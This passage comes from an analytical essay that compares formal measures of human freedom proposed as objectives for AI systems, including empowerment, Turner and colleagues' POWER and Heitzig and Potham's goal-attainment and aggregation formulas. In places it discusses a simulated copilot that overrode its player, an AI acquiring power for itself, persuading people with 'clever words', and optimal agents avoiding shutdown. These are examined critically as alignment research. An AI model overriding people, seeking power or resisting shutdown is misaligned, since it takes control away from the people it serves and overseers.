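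In the user study, 18 people worked on one of two programming problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained by this method. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which during the test. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%, p = 0.015) said they would most enjoy using the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative increase of 31%. The trained assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and participants later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

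These are encouraging results for a small study, but they don't show that empowerment is the reason. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the other's, and people may like to be interrupted less. Participants rejected more than 90% of what either assistant offered. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 17 accepted suggestions per person from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The threshold was also much looser than in the example. At η = 4, used in the human study, the training text includes continuations to which the model assigned a probability of only 1 in 16.

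Ellis and colleagues also had language models play the programmer on 554 competition problems. Their training raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with more ordinary fine-tuning. However, the ordinary fine-tuning often made the assistants worse, and the gains over the best alternative depended on which model played the programmer.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with the new training | Solved with the best alternative |
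|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |

The difference in the last row is about the size of the standard error.

The training rule is a long way from the original definition. Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over everything a person could do for n steps. Effective empowerment replaces this with what she actually does, and Ellis and colleagues then consider only the next thing she writes. They also replace the mutual information with an upper bound. Since

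I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A),

her influence on the result can't exceed the uncertainty H(A) about what she will write. They estimate this uncertainty from a single piece of text, using a language model's guess in place of her real habits. By the end, nothing in the rule measures whether her choice affects the outcome. The rule measures only how well a language model can predict her.

Predictable text is a sign that the programmer has little effective empowerment at that point, but surprising text isn't a sign that she has a lot, because the bound works in only one direction. A variable's name, for example, can be very hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. Mistaking surprise for empowerment is probably harmless in a code editor, where the programmer can always reject the suggestion, but it matters more elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment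 in real conversations with AI assistants, calls for benchmarks of empowering behaviour. A benchmark based only on predictability wouldn't distinguish trivial choices from important ones.

### People who always choose the same thing

The same inequality causes a deeper problem for effective empowerment as a measure of freedom. Like the driver who always turns left, a woman who could spend her Sundays anywhere but always visits her mother scores zero, the same as if someone had locked her in her mother's house. An AI could raise her score to 1 bit, without making her any freer, by persuading her to toss a coin every week to choose between her mother's house and the beach.

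Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for her. That would help with filling in forms, but people are often most predictable in the things they care most about, such as writing to a friend every week or voting for the party they have always supported. An assistant trained to complete whatever is predictable might write the letters and cast the vote, taking over choices that are plainly theirs to make.

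Empowerment in the original sense avoids this problem, but it doesn't depend on what she wants either. Suppose three of the four doors lead to broom cupboards and the fourth leads to the room where she works. Her empowerment is 2 bits, the same as if all four led to rooms she loved. An AI maximising her empowerment would add a door to another broom cupboard rather than repair the heating in her workroom, because the extra door adds 0.32 bits.

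It is also unclear how much control is desirable. The AI researcher David Abel defines plasticity as how much an agent's experiences influence its actions, and has formalised it as the mirror image of empowerment. In Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), a summary of a talk, Abel argues that no agent can have the maximum of both at once. People need some plasticity to learn from what happens to them, so the most empowered life, on this definition, may leave little room for changing one's mind.

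### Cannell's case for empowerment

Despite these difficulties, Cannell argues that an AI that empowers people wouldn't need a detailed model of their values. Whatever people want in the distant future, they are more likely to get it if they are alive, healthy, knowledgeable and rich. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually treat it as a danger, because it gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to seek power. Cannell wants to use it to benefit people. If V is what a person values and P is her power, then as the discount factor approaches 1, a plan that maximises the discounted sum of P should be nearly the same as one that maximises the discounted sum of V. The AI can then maximise P without learning V.

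This takes the economists' argument about uncertain tastes to its limit. If nobody knows what people will want in a thousand years, the AI should keep open as many possibilities as it can. Cannell adds that any very capable AI will need to estimate its own empowerment in order to plan well, so building an altruistic one mostly means making it estimate ours instead. Cannell accepts the awkward consequence that an altruistic AI would also begin by acquiring power for itself, so people couldn't tell it from a selfish one by watching it.

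The weak point is that people with different goals want the same things only until they start to pursue those goals. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a voyage behave alike until they spend the money. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, objected that an AI designed to make a person powerful has an incentive to stop her from using her power, because using it may reduce it. Some experimental evidence supports this. Du and colleagues also built an AI copilot for a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on the moon. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft can reach fewer places once it has landed.

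Cannell replied that the game is too short to test the argument. In a longer mission with limited fuel, the craft would crash unless it landed, so landing would also be the empowering choice. That may be true of the spacecraft, but it depends on landing being good for future power. Having a child or spending the day tied to a tree in protest may never bring a net gain in future power, and people should be able to do both. Cannell concedes that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost", and suggests learning people's short-term values separately. This concession is bigger than it seems, because nearly everything people do with their freedom involves giving up some options for something they want more. The AI would need to know what they want before it could tell when to let them do so.

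Another commenter asked how the objective would distinguish between two plans. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday she gathers more resources herself. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI would not need to brainwash anyone, because it would be better at producing wealth than any brainwashed human. Even if this is right, she is safe only as long as brainwashing is less efficient. The post itself says that using "clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment would probably be an easy early gain.

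The commenter JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising only her empowerment would never want her to give up. Cannell later argued that this counts in favour of the objective, because suicidal wishes come from suffering people would rather have removed, so an AI that understood their deeper wishes would prevent suicide too. That may be a reasonable view of what is good for people, but it doesn't describe self-determination. JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the objective had failed.

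One commenter objected to the definition itself, imagining a machine that encrypts whatever a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment would be enormous because every action would lead to a different future, but she would have no idea which action led to which future. Likewise, if each of the four doors always leads to its own room but none has a sign, her empowerment is 2 bits, the same as with signs, because capacity measures what someone who knew how the building worked could do in her place. The first time she picks a door, she has no more control over where she ends up than if the rooms were random.

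Cannell noticed a related problem with simple calculations of capacity, which count outcomes that nobody could bring about in practice. For example, anyone could transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to themselves today by typing the right string of characters, so the calculation treats that money as already within their reach, even though nobody could find the string. Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach, which requires a model of how people think and what they know. Heitzig and Potham likewise object that empowerment doesn't account for people's limited rationality or for whether they can attain their goals. Their alternative measures how reliably a person could reach each possible goal if she had it.

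## Measuring freedom by the goals a person can reach

Philosophers and economists were measuring freedom by what people can achieve long before anyone tried to program an AI to do it. In the capability approach, which Amartya Sen developed in the 1980s and Martha Nussbaum extended, a person's freedom is what she is really able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists being well-nourished, getting married, being educated and travelling as examples of capabilities. A capability that someone has used is called a functioning. A woman who is fasting and a woman who is starving are equally hungry, but only the fasting woman has the capability to eat.

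London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, wrote the approach out in symbols for people who build AI systems. A person has resources x, personal characteristics c and social conditions s, and she chooses a way f of using what she has. The result is a list b of everything she does and is:

b = f(x; s, c).

A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but it may stop being safe when she is 85. Free library books are little use to a villager who cannot get to town. Each list b describes a whole way of living, and the set of all the lists a person could bring about is called Q. Q therefore also shows which things she can have together. A woman who can have either a career or children has a smaller Q than one who can have both.

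Because Q includes wretched lives, London and Heidari define real freedom as the part of Q in which she reaches a minimum level of certain fundamental capabilities. They point to Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes staying alive and healthy, using one's imagination, reasoning about how to live, affiliation with other people, play, and some control over one's surroundings. An AI system must never take away the last way of living that meets all the minimums. She can still choose to live below one of them, for example by never taking time off, as long as she could do otherwise.

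On its own, this rule would let an AI reduce a thousand acceptable ways of living to one. London and Heidari therefore also protect the life plans a person has thought through, but an AI would have to know that person's values to apply that protection. They don't intend anyone to automate their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries.

Sen rejected a fixed list of capabilities because what matters differs from person to person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes several other ways to choose what goes on the list, including Sabina Alkire's participatory approach and Elizabeth Anderson's focus on democratic citizenship. Even with an agreed list, an AI would have to work out from its world model whether somebody has enough "affiliation" or "play".

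### Averaging over possible goals

A measure can avoid the list by covering every goal a person might have, important or not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power in this way, though for AI systems. It examines whether a capable AI would seek power whatever its goal, so it needed a definition that didn't depend on any particular goal.

They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) the most discounted reward an agent could collect from s onwards. Then

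POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average covers many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can't change, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose the woman in the hallway must pick a door and stay in the room behind it, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With one open door, she gets 0.5 on average. With k open doors, she can pick the best room, and the highest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), so her power is 0.67 with two doors and 0.8 with four. If every door leads to a random room, her power falls back to 0.5.

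With this definition, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. They caution that the result doesn't prove real AI systems will seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal.

The average depends on how likely each goal is. If the only goal with any probability is to be in a certain sealed room, someone sealed in that room has the maximum possible power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering every possible reshuffling of rewards among states. If one state offers a copy of everything another offers, at least as many reshufflings give it more power than the other state as give it less. This is convincing only if all the reshufflings deserve equal weight, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others.

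The definition also counts everyone as having the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. An appendix therefore replaces the best possible policy with the one the agent would actually come up with for each goal. Its example has five final outcomes, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything has a power of 0.83, one that hasn't found those two actions has 0.75, and one that acts at random has 0.5.

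### How reliably a person could reach each goal

Heitzig and Potham's measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* applies to people and accounts for their limitations from the start. A goal is the set of states in which the person has achieved it. "Be at the station", for example, includes every state in which she is there, whatever the weather. The AI needs a model of what she would do if she had each goal, including her habits and mistakes, but it doesn't try to guess which goals she has.

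Goal-attainment capability, C, is the discounted probability that she would reach a particular goal if she had it. It is 1 if she has already achieved the goal and 0 if everything has ended without her achieving it. Otherwise

C(now) = γ · expected value of C(next step).

In the earlier example of the driver at home, with γ = 0.9 and no mistakes, C is 1 for the goal of being at home because she is already there. The left turn always gets her to the shop in one step, so C is 0.9 for the shop. The right turn gets her to the station nine times in ten and otherwise back home to try again, so for the station C = 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × C), which gives C ≈ 0.89.

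Individual power, I, combines all her possible goals into one number:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ.

The parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the driver has log2(1 + 0.81 + 0.79), or about 1.38 bits. If she can reach any of k goals for certain and at once, she has log2(k) bits. The AI then combines people's scores, giving more weight to lower scores.

### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. Until she reaches a goal, C must depend only on the probabilities of what C will be at the next step, and it must increase when those prospects improve. If two actions lead to the same next state with the same probability, that shared possibility must not affect which action gives the higher C. C must be 0 if she can't reach the goal and less than 1 until she does.

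A standard theorem of decision theory shows that, under these axioms, C must be an increasing function of an average, but it doesn't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest form, which they call a pragmatic choice, because they say further axioms would be hard to defend or complicated to state. Leaving discounting aside, their formula scores a 50% chance of reaching a goal at 0.5, but the axioms would equally allow averaging the squares of C and taking the square root, which scores the same chance at 0.71.

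The axioms for I determine more of the formula. Power must depend only on how reachable the goals are, not on what they are. It must rise when any goal becomes more reachable and stay the same when an unreachable goal is added to the list. A goal that is equally reachable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. These conditions require a sum over goals. Delaying everything equally must also leave rankings unchanged, and concentrating capability in the more reachable goals must raise the score. With these two conditions added, each term has to be C raised to a power greater than 1.

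The logarithm follows from an axiom that power adds across independent parts of life. If what a person does at work has no effect on what she does in her garden, and each of her goals combines one from work with one from the garden, her total power must be the sum of her power at work and her power in the garden. Heitzig and Potham (2025) had used the logarithm in an earlier version of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The new argument is exact only without discounting. If she can finish a report and plant a tree in the same step, with γ = 0.9, then C is 0.9 for each goal and also 0.9 for the pair, but the proof needs the pair's C to be the product, 0.81.

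The most questionable axiom is the one that favours concentration. Its rationale is that an AI should make people's prospects more reliable. With ζ = 2, a woman who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but if she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases. But the axiom also applies where nothing becomes more reliable overall. Suppose she has a 50% chance of succeeding whether she tries to become a doctor or a lawyer. The AI could make law certain and medicine impossible. Her score would rise, because 1² + 0² is more than 0.5² + 0.5². If she is equally likely to want either career, her chance of getting the one she wants is still 50%, but if she wants medicine, she now has no chance of becoming a doctor.

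No axiom fixes the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible rooms, a woman who can choose freely has 2 bits, one who always ends up in the same room has 0, and one who ends up in a random room has −2. They interpret the last case as nature having all the power. However, this calculation leaves out the hallway she is standing in, which their rule that every state must belong to at least one goal requires them to include. Including it adds 1 to each sum, so the scores become 2.32, 1 and 0.32, which are no longer symmetrical.

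### The same doors, measured by empowerment

Heitzig and Potham compared their measure with empowerment for a single choice among final outcomes, leaving out the starting state. They proved that if ζ = 1 and the person makes no mistakes, her individual power is at least as high as her empowerment. If each door leads to its own room 70% of the time, she has 0.64 bits of empowerment and log2(4 × 0.7) = 1.49 bits of individual power. For higher ζ, individual power is at least as high as empowerment minus ζ − 1 times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once her action is known. This bound is loose in the example, where with ζ = 2 her individual power is 0.97 bits and the reduced empowerment is −0.71.

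More importantly, individual power, unlike empowerment, depends on what the person would actually do. If the four doors have no signs, she can only guess which door leads where. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but each C falls to 0.25, and her individual power is −2 bits.

Both forms of empowerment give the same score to a mother who always turns left for her children and a smoker who always turns left out of addiction, but the model of behaviour distinguishes them. The mother would turn right if she wanted to go to the station. The smoker might turn left even if she wanted to go there, so her C for the station is close to zero. Similarly, the woman who visits her mother every Sunday keeps her full score as long as she would get to the beach if she wanted to.

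This is an improvement, but the AI has to know how people would pursue goals they have never had. Years of Sunday visits provide little evidence about what the daughter would do if she wanted to go to the beach. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, a kind of wishful thinking. For example, an AI that wrongly believed everyone could find the right door would have no reason to put up signs.

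C also depends on the AI's policy. The copilot that kept a spacecraft hovering to preserve its options would score badly on this measure if it never let the player land, because C would be zero for every goal that requires landing.

### How many options to offer

An AI that maximises empowerment should offer as many distinct outcomes as possible. Heitzig and Potham's measure leads to a limit on that number when people make mistakes.

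They use a standard model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best one. Suppose a menu has k options and each achieves a different goal. The one she wants has a value of 1 to her and the rest have 0, so she picks the right one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

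There are k goals and each has the same C, so her power is

I = log2(k · p^ζ) = log2 k + ζ log2 e^β − ζ log2(e^β + k − 1).

Adding an option increases the first term but also makes a mistake more likely, which increases the amount subtracted at the end. At the best size, the two effects balance:

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19.1, so the best menu has 19 options.

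| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 | 5.32 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

With the best menu for β = 3, she picks the wrong option almost half the time. When ζ = 2, the same is true for other values of β, unless she chooses almost at random. For a more careful person, the AI adds options until she makes mistakes just as often. Few people would want an assistant that led them to order the wrong dinner that often. A higher ζ helps: with ζ = 3, the best menu has 9 or 10 options and she picks the right one about 70% of the time.

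The result is also very sensitive to β. A menu for someone with β = 2 should have about 6 options, and a menu for someone with β = 4 should have about 54. The measure would also reward the AI for raising β itself, for example by organising the menu better.

### When to ask for confirmation

Suppose a person wants a robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when asked. The robot can commit in advance to acting only after k matching answers in a row (an order and k − 1 confirmations). If the answers don't all match, it starts again. Each answer takes one time step, and γ is 0.99.

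In one round, she gives k correct answers with probability 0.9^k and k wrong ones with probability 0.1^k. Otherwise the answers are mixed, which happens with probability q = 1 − 0.9^k − 0.1^k. Treating every round as k steps long, her capability for the goal she has is

C = γ^k · (0.9^k + q · C), so C = γ^k · 0.9^k / (1 − γ^k · q).

If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.891. With one confirmation it is 0.964, and with two it is 0.958. The robot should therefore wait for one confirmation before obeying an order. Further confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would lower C by more than preventing them would raise it.

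The best number of confirmations depends on the error rate. By the same formula, the robot should ask for none at 1% and two at 30%. At 48% it should go back to one, because her confirmations are then hardly better than coin tosses and many rounds would end in mixed answers. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for any, because empowerment does not account for human error.

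Heitzig and Potham keep the calculation simple by assuming that the robot cares only about her current power. A robot that also cared about her later power would have another reason to wait, since she can still change her mind until it acts. It would obey eventually, because otherwise she could never reach either goal.

The formula does not account for what A and B are, so the robot asks the person once, both for a choice between tea and coffee and for a choice between keeping and deleting her family photographs.

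### Which goals count, and for how much

Heitzig and Potham hope an AI can be useful without knowing anyone's actual goals. Their measure of freedom still requires someone to supply a list of possible goals, and different lists give very different scores.

The only firm requirement for the list of goals is that every state must belong to at least one goal. A single goal containing every possible state meets this requirement, but then everyone has exactly 0 bits, in prison or not, because they have already achieved it. At the other extreme, every non-empty set of outcomes could be a goal. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes would then have 15 goals and 3.9 bits, and with eight outcomes she would have 255 goals and 8 bits. If only single outcomes count as goals, she has 2 bits with four outcomes and 3 bits with eight, so doubling her outcomes adds one bit instead of about four.

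The list also has to include the right combinations of goals. If the only goals are a career and children, a woman who can have both scores the same as a woman who has to choose, because each can reach either goal. The measure distinguishes the two women only if having both is listed as a separate goal. London and Heidari's Q avoids this problem because it consists of whole ways of living.

How finely the list divides goals matters just as much. Suppose a woman can get to either the clinic or the pub in her village. If each place counts as one goal, she has 1 bit. If each of the pub's 15 tables counts as a separate goal, she has 16 goals and 4 bits. An AI that could keep only one of the two places open would then choose the pub, because the tables alone are worth 3.9 bits and the clinic alone is worth 0.

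Heitzig and Potham recognise that uneven division can distort the score, and suggest making every state in the world model a goal to avoid writing a separate list. But then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world. In their 2025 paper, they had advised against using single states as goals for the related reason that such goals behave badly when someone refines the model. The new suggestion also treats different routes to the same place as different goals, so building a second road to the pub would count as making the villagers freer even if nobody needed it.

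Finally, every goal on the list counts equally. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of reaching her dying mother in time, and the AI can either make this certain or give her a new ringtone for her phone. Leaving discounting aside, making the visit certain raises C² from 0.25 to 1, which adds 0.75 to the sum. The ringtone adds 1, because it is a new goal she is certain to reach. London and Heidari make a similar objection to an earlier formal model of robot assistance, which counts help with trivial goals as assistance even if it has nothing to do with the person's well-being.

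A defender of equal weights can borrow Cannell's argument that food, health and freedom from prison make thousands of other goals easier to reach, so an AI that considers the future will protect them even if it doesn't know they are vital. This is a good answer for food, but it doesn't help with the visit to her mother, which matters for its own sake and may not make other goals easier to reach.

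Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the AI could start by weighting all goals equally, then learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight each goal in the sum by its probability. The ringtone would then count for very little. But this brings back the problem with Arrow's formula for uncertain preferences. If there is a 60% chance that Jill wants to teach, closing engineering to her would reduce her measured freedom by 0.74 bits. Once the AI is 99% sure, the reduction would be only 0.014 bits.

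They also suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would need no information about Jill and would probably leave out most of the absurd goals. But language models learn from what people have written, so the list might divide popular subjects into many goals and neglected ones into few. Like the list of reasonable preferences in Foster's example, it might also inherit the writers' prejudices about careers for women.

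A developer could instead fix the weights, or set minimum levels for a few goals as London and Heidari do, so that no number of ringtones could make up for the loss of something vital. This would give up the claim to neutrality and reopen the argument about what belongs on Nussbaum's list. But people could read the list and object to it, which is much harder when the weights depend on details of the world model, such as how many tables it includes in a pub.

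## Combining many people's freedom into one score

To maximise freedom for all, an AI with a perfect measure of one person's freedom would still need a rule for deciding which result is better overall, because most of its actions will help some people more than others.

Suppose an AI has four hours a day to divide between two people, Omar and Lena. Without help, each has only one option, and each hour of help doubles the number of options a person can reach with certainty. Two hours each would give them four options apiece, written (4, 4). Three hours for Omar and one for Lena would give (8, 2), and all four hours for Omar would give (16, 1).

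| Options (Omar, Lena) | Options added up | Bits added up | Options of the worse-off person | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| (8, 2) | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 | 0.68 |
| (16, 1) | 17 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 | −0.09 |

An AI that added up options would give all its help to Omar, because doubling someone's options adds more when they already have many. An AI that added up bits would have no reason to prefer any of the three, since each hour of help adds one bit whoever gets it. Whether Lena gets any help therefore depends on the unit of freedom, which the slogan doesn't specify.

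The simplest rule that considers how freedom is shared ranks outcomes only by the freedom of the person who has least, so it favours (4, 4). Economists call this rule maximin. In *Unjust inequalities*, the philosopher Van Parijs (2021) applies it to real freedom. He holds that inequalities are unjust if and only if they come from institutions that leave the least free with less real freedom than they could sustainably have under other institutions. Maximin ranks (4, 4) and (1,000, 4) as equally good. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next least free person, so it ranks (1,000, 4) higher. But both rules rank (4, 4) above (1,000, 3), however much freedom the freer person has.

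### Heitzig and Potham's formula

The last column of the table comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which combines people's individual power I, the score for how many goals each can reliably reach, into

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ · I), summed over all people.

Each person contributes a penalty, 2^(−ξ · I), which shrinks as their power, I, grows. When ξ (xi) is 1 and the options are certain, the penalty is 1 divided by the number of options. For two people with 8 and 2 options, the penalties are 1/8 and 1/2, which add up to 0.625, and −log2 of 0.625 is 0.68.

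The parameter ξ sets the inequality aversion, which is how much extra weight people with less power get. At ξ = 1, (1,000, 3) scores 1.58, higher than (4, 4). Above about ξ = 2.4, (4, 4) scores higher, and as ξ increases further, the formula approaches maximin.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. P must depend only on people's individual power, must rise when anyone's power rises, and must treat everyone alike (anonymity). People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher. Slowing everybody's progress towards every goal by the same factor must not change the ranking either. Adding an infinitely powerful person must leave P unchanged. Finally, they require one of two fairness conditions:

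- Inequality aversion: moving some bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are too large for any gain to another, equally powerful person to make up.

The condition about slowing everyone down leaves three ways to combine people. The AI can add up a positive power of each person's number of options, the logarithm of that number, or penalties that shrink towards zero. Adding options is an example of the first, and adding bits of the second. Either fairness condition excludes them. The axiom about the infinitely powerful person is enough on its own to exclude them, because such a person would make either total infinite. A final axiom, about independent parts of one person's life, gives the logarithm at the front.

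Inequality aversion is a stronger assumption here than it sounds, because it applies to bits rather than numbers of options. Going from (8, 2) to (4, 4) moves one bit from Omar to Lena, so anyone who accepts the axiom must consider it an improvement, even though the total number of options falls from ten to eight. A person who thinks Omar's four lost options matter more than Lena's two new ones has a reason to reject the axiom.

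The formula doesn't always lead to equal shares either. Suppose four hours of help can be divided between two people who each have one option. Two hours achieve nothing for either person, but four hours would give one of them sixteen options. An equal split leaves both with one option and a P of −1, while giving all four hours to one person raises P to −0.09. Heitzig and Potham accept this, and expect unequal splits only when the benefits of concentrating resources are very large.

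### Taking away a person's last choice

In their earlier version of the formula, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it stops the AI from taking away a person's last choice between two options to benefit one other person. They later worked out how this protection depends on ξ and on the number of people who would gain.

Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each. Each contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξ), so the total is (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ). The AI then takes away one person's choice, which raises that person's penalty to 1. However much power the other k people gain, their penalties stay above zero, so the new total is more than 1. The change therefore lowers P whenever the old total was at most 1, and this is true if

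k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

At ξ = 1, the protection holds with one other person but fails with two. If three people have two options each, their penalties are 0.5 each and add up to 1.5. Reducing one person to a single option while giving the other two five options each lowers the total to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so under this score the AI should do it.

Small gains to many people can have the same effect. Taking away one person's last choice raises the total penalty by 0.5. Giving one more option to someone who has 1,000 lowers it by about 0.000001, so just over half a million such gains outweigh the loss.

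To protect one person against gains to eight billion others who each start with 1 bit, 2^ξ must be greater than eight billion, so ξ must be about 33. If the others start with 10 bits each, a ξ of about 3.3 is enough, because their penalties are already small.

Such a high value can also let a small gain for the worst-off person outweigh large losses for everyone else. Suppose one person has 1 bit and eight billion people have 3 bits each. At ξ = 33, raising that one person to 1.01 bits would justify cutting everyone else to 2.1 bits, from eight options to just over four. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, that person would gain 0.01 bits from a 12% chance of reaching a third goal.

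The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed that this problem affects more than one formula. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), they asked whether a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. They proved that anyone who answers no, and who also accepts that copying the whole population shouldn't change which distribution is better, has to accept maximin. Maximin gives the worst-off full priority, even when a tiny gain for them requires large losses for any number of better-off people.

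P passes the copying test for any fixed ξ, because copying everyone multiplies all the totals by the same number. Since P is not maximin, enough tiny gains will always outweigh a large loss to the worst-off. A developer could raise ξ as the population grows, but then the AI would judge the same conflict differently in a village and in a city made up of copies of that village. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for a middle position between no priority for the worse-off and absolute priority. P is also between the two, but it still sums across people.

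Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a person's last bit has no special status under P. Subtracting the same number of bits from everyone never changes a ranking, so the limit on k is the same at every level. At ξ = 33, the AI could not halve one person's 1,024 options to benefit eight billion others who also have 1,024, just as it could not reduce someone from two options to one. A minimal right would protect the person with two options but would not settle the other case.

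Van Parijs puts rights before maximin. Gough (1996) explains in *Justifying Basic Income* that a free society, in this theory, must first have a well-enforced structure of rights under which each person owns herself, and only then give the greatest possible opportunity to those who have least. An AI could likewise treat some rights as fixed limits and use P only to choose among the actions they allow.

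### Later years and uncertain futures

An AI also has to weigh freedom now against freedom later, and safe plans against risky ones. Heitzig and Potham handle both in the same way as differences between people, and get a long-term score

L = −log2 of the expected value of (Σ γᵗ · 2^(−η · Pₜ))^ρ.

Pₜ is the combined score in year t, and 2^(−η · Pₜ) is the penalty for that year. The AI discounts the penalties by γ, adds them up, raises the total to the power ρ (rho) and averages the result over possible futures.

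The parameter η (eta) determines how strongly the AI avoids bad years. Suppose the AI can keep P at 2 for ever, or let it fall to 1 for one year in return for a permanent improvement afterwards. If γ is 0.9 and η is 1, a permanent rise to 2.2 is enough to justify the bad year. At η = 3, P would have to rise above 2.7, and at η = 4 no improvement would be enough. When η is lower, many slightly better years can outweigh one bad year, just as many small gains can outweigh one person's last choice.

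The discount factor also affects how much the freedom of future people counts. At 0.9 per year, a penalty a century from now has less than one thirty-thousandth of the weight of the same penalty today, so the freedom of people alive then hardly affects what the AI does. At 0.99, the penalty keeps 37% of its weight.

Higher values of ρ make the AI avoid uncertainty more. At ρ = 1, a coin toss between futures scoring 1 and 3 is worth 1.68, less than a future certain to score 2. Heitzig and Potham point out that L can be calculated one step at a time only if ρ is 1. This is a practical reason to choose that value, but it has nothing to do with how much risk an AI should take with people's freedom.

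The result also depends on whether scores are combined first across people or over time. Suppose Omar has eight options and Lena two, and the AI can either keep things this way for two years or swap their options after the first. L gives both plans the same score, because every year has one person with eight options and one with two. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first calculates each person's lifetime score and then combines these scores across people. With ξ at 2 and the other parameters at 1, the alternative scores the swap higher, because Lena then doesn't have fewer options in both years. They kept the original order mainly for pragmatic reasons, such as that it gives a score for the present population that machine-learning methods can use as a reward.

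### Settings that no observation can supply

Heitzig and Potham call six of the parameters normative.

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor for goals (in C) | More weight for goals that take a long time to reach |
| ζ | More weight for goals a person can reach reliably |
| ξ | More weight for people with less power |
| Discount factor for years (in L) | More weight for people's power in the future |
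| η | Stronger avoidance of bad years |
| ρ | Stronger avoidance of uncertainty |

An AI could estimate from behaviour how often Lena picks the wrong item from a menu. But no observation would show that ξ should be 1 rather than 33, so somebody has to choose the value.

Giving everyone equal weight is also a value judgement. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an experimental assistant adds its user's empowerment to a bystander's with equal weights, though the paper acknowledges that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

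There is little experimental evidence about how these settings work. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. It succeeded in all five training runs. But the simulation contained only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot would divide its help among several people.

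### Comparing one person's freedom with another's

Any rule that gives priority to people with less freedom requires a way to tell who has less. In *Real freedom and distributive justice*, Richard Arneson notes that a society could equalise freedom, maximise it or apply maximin to it, but he sets that choice aside to ask the more basic question of whether freedom in any sense is the right thing to compare between people.

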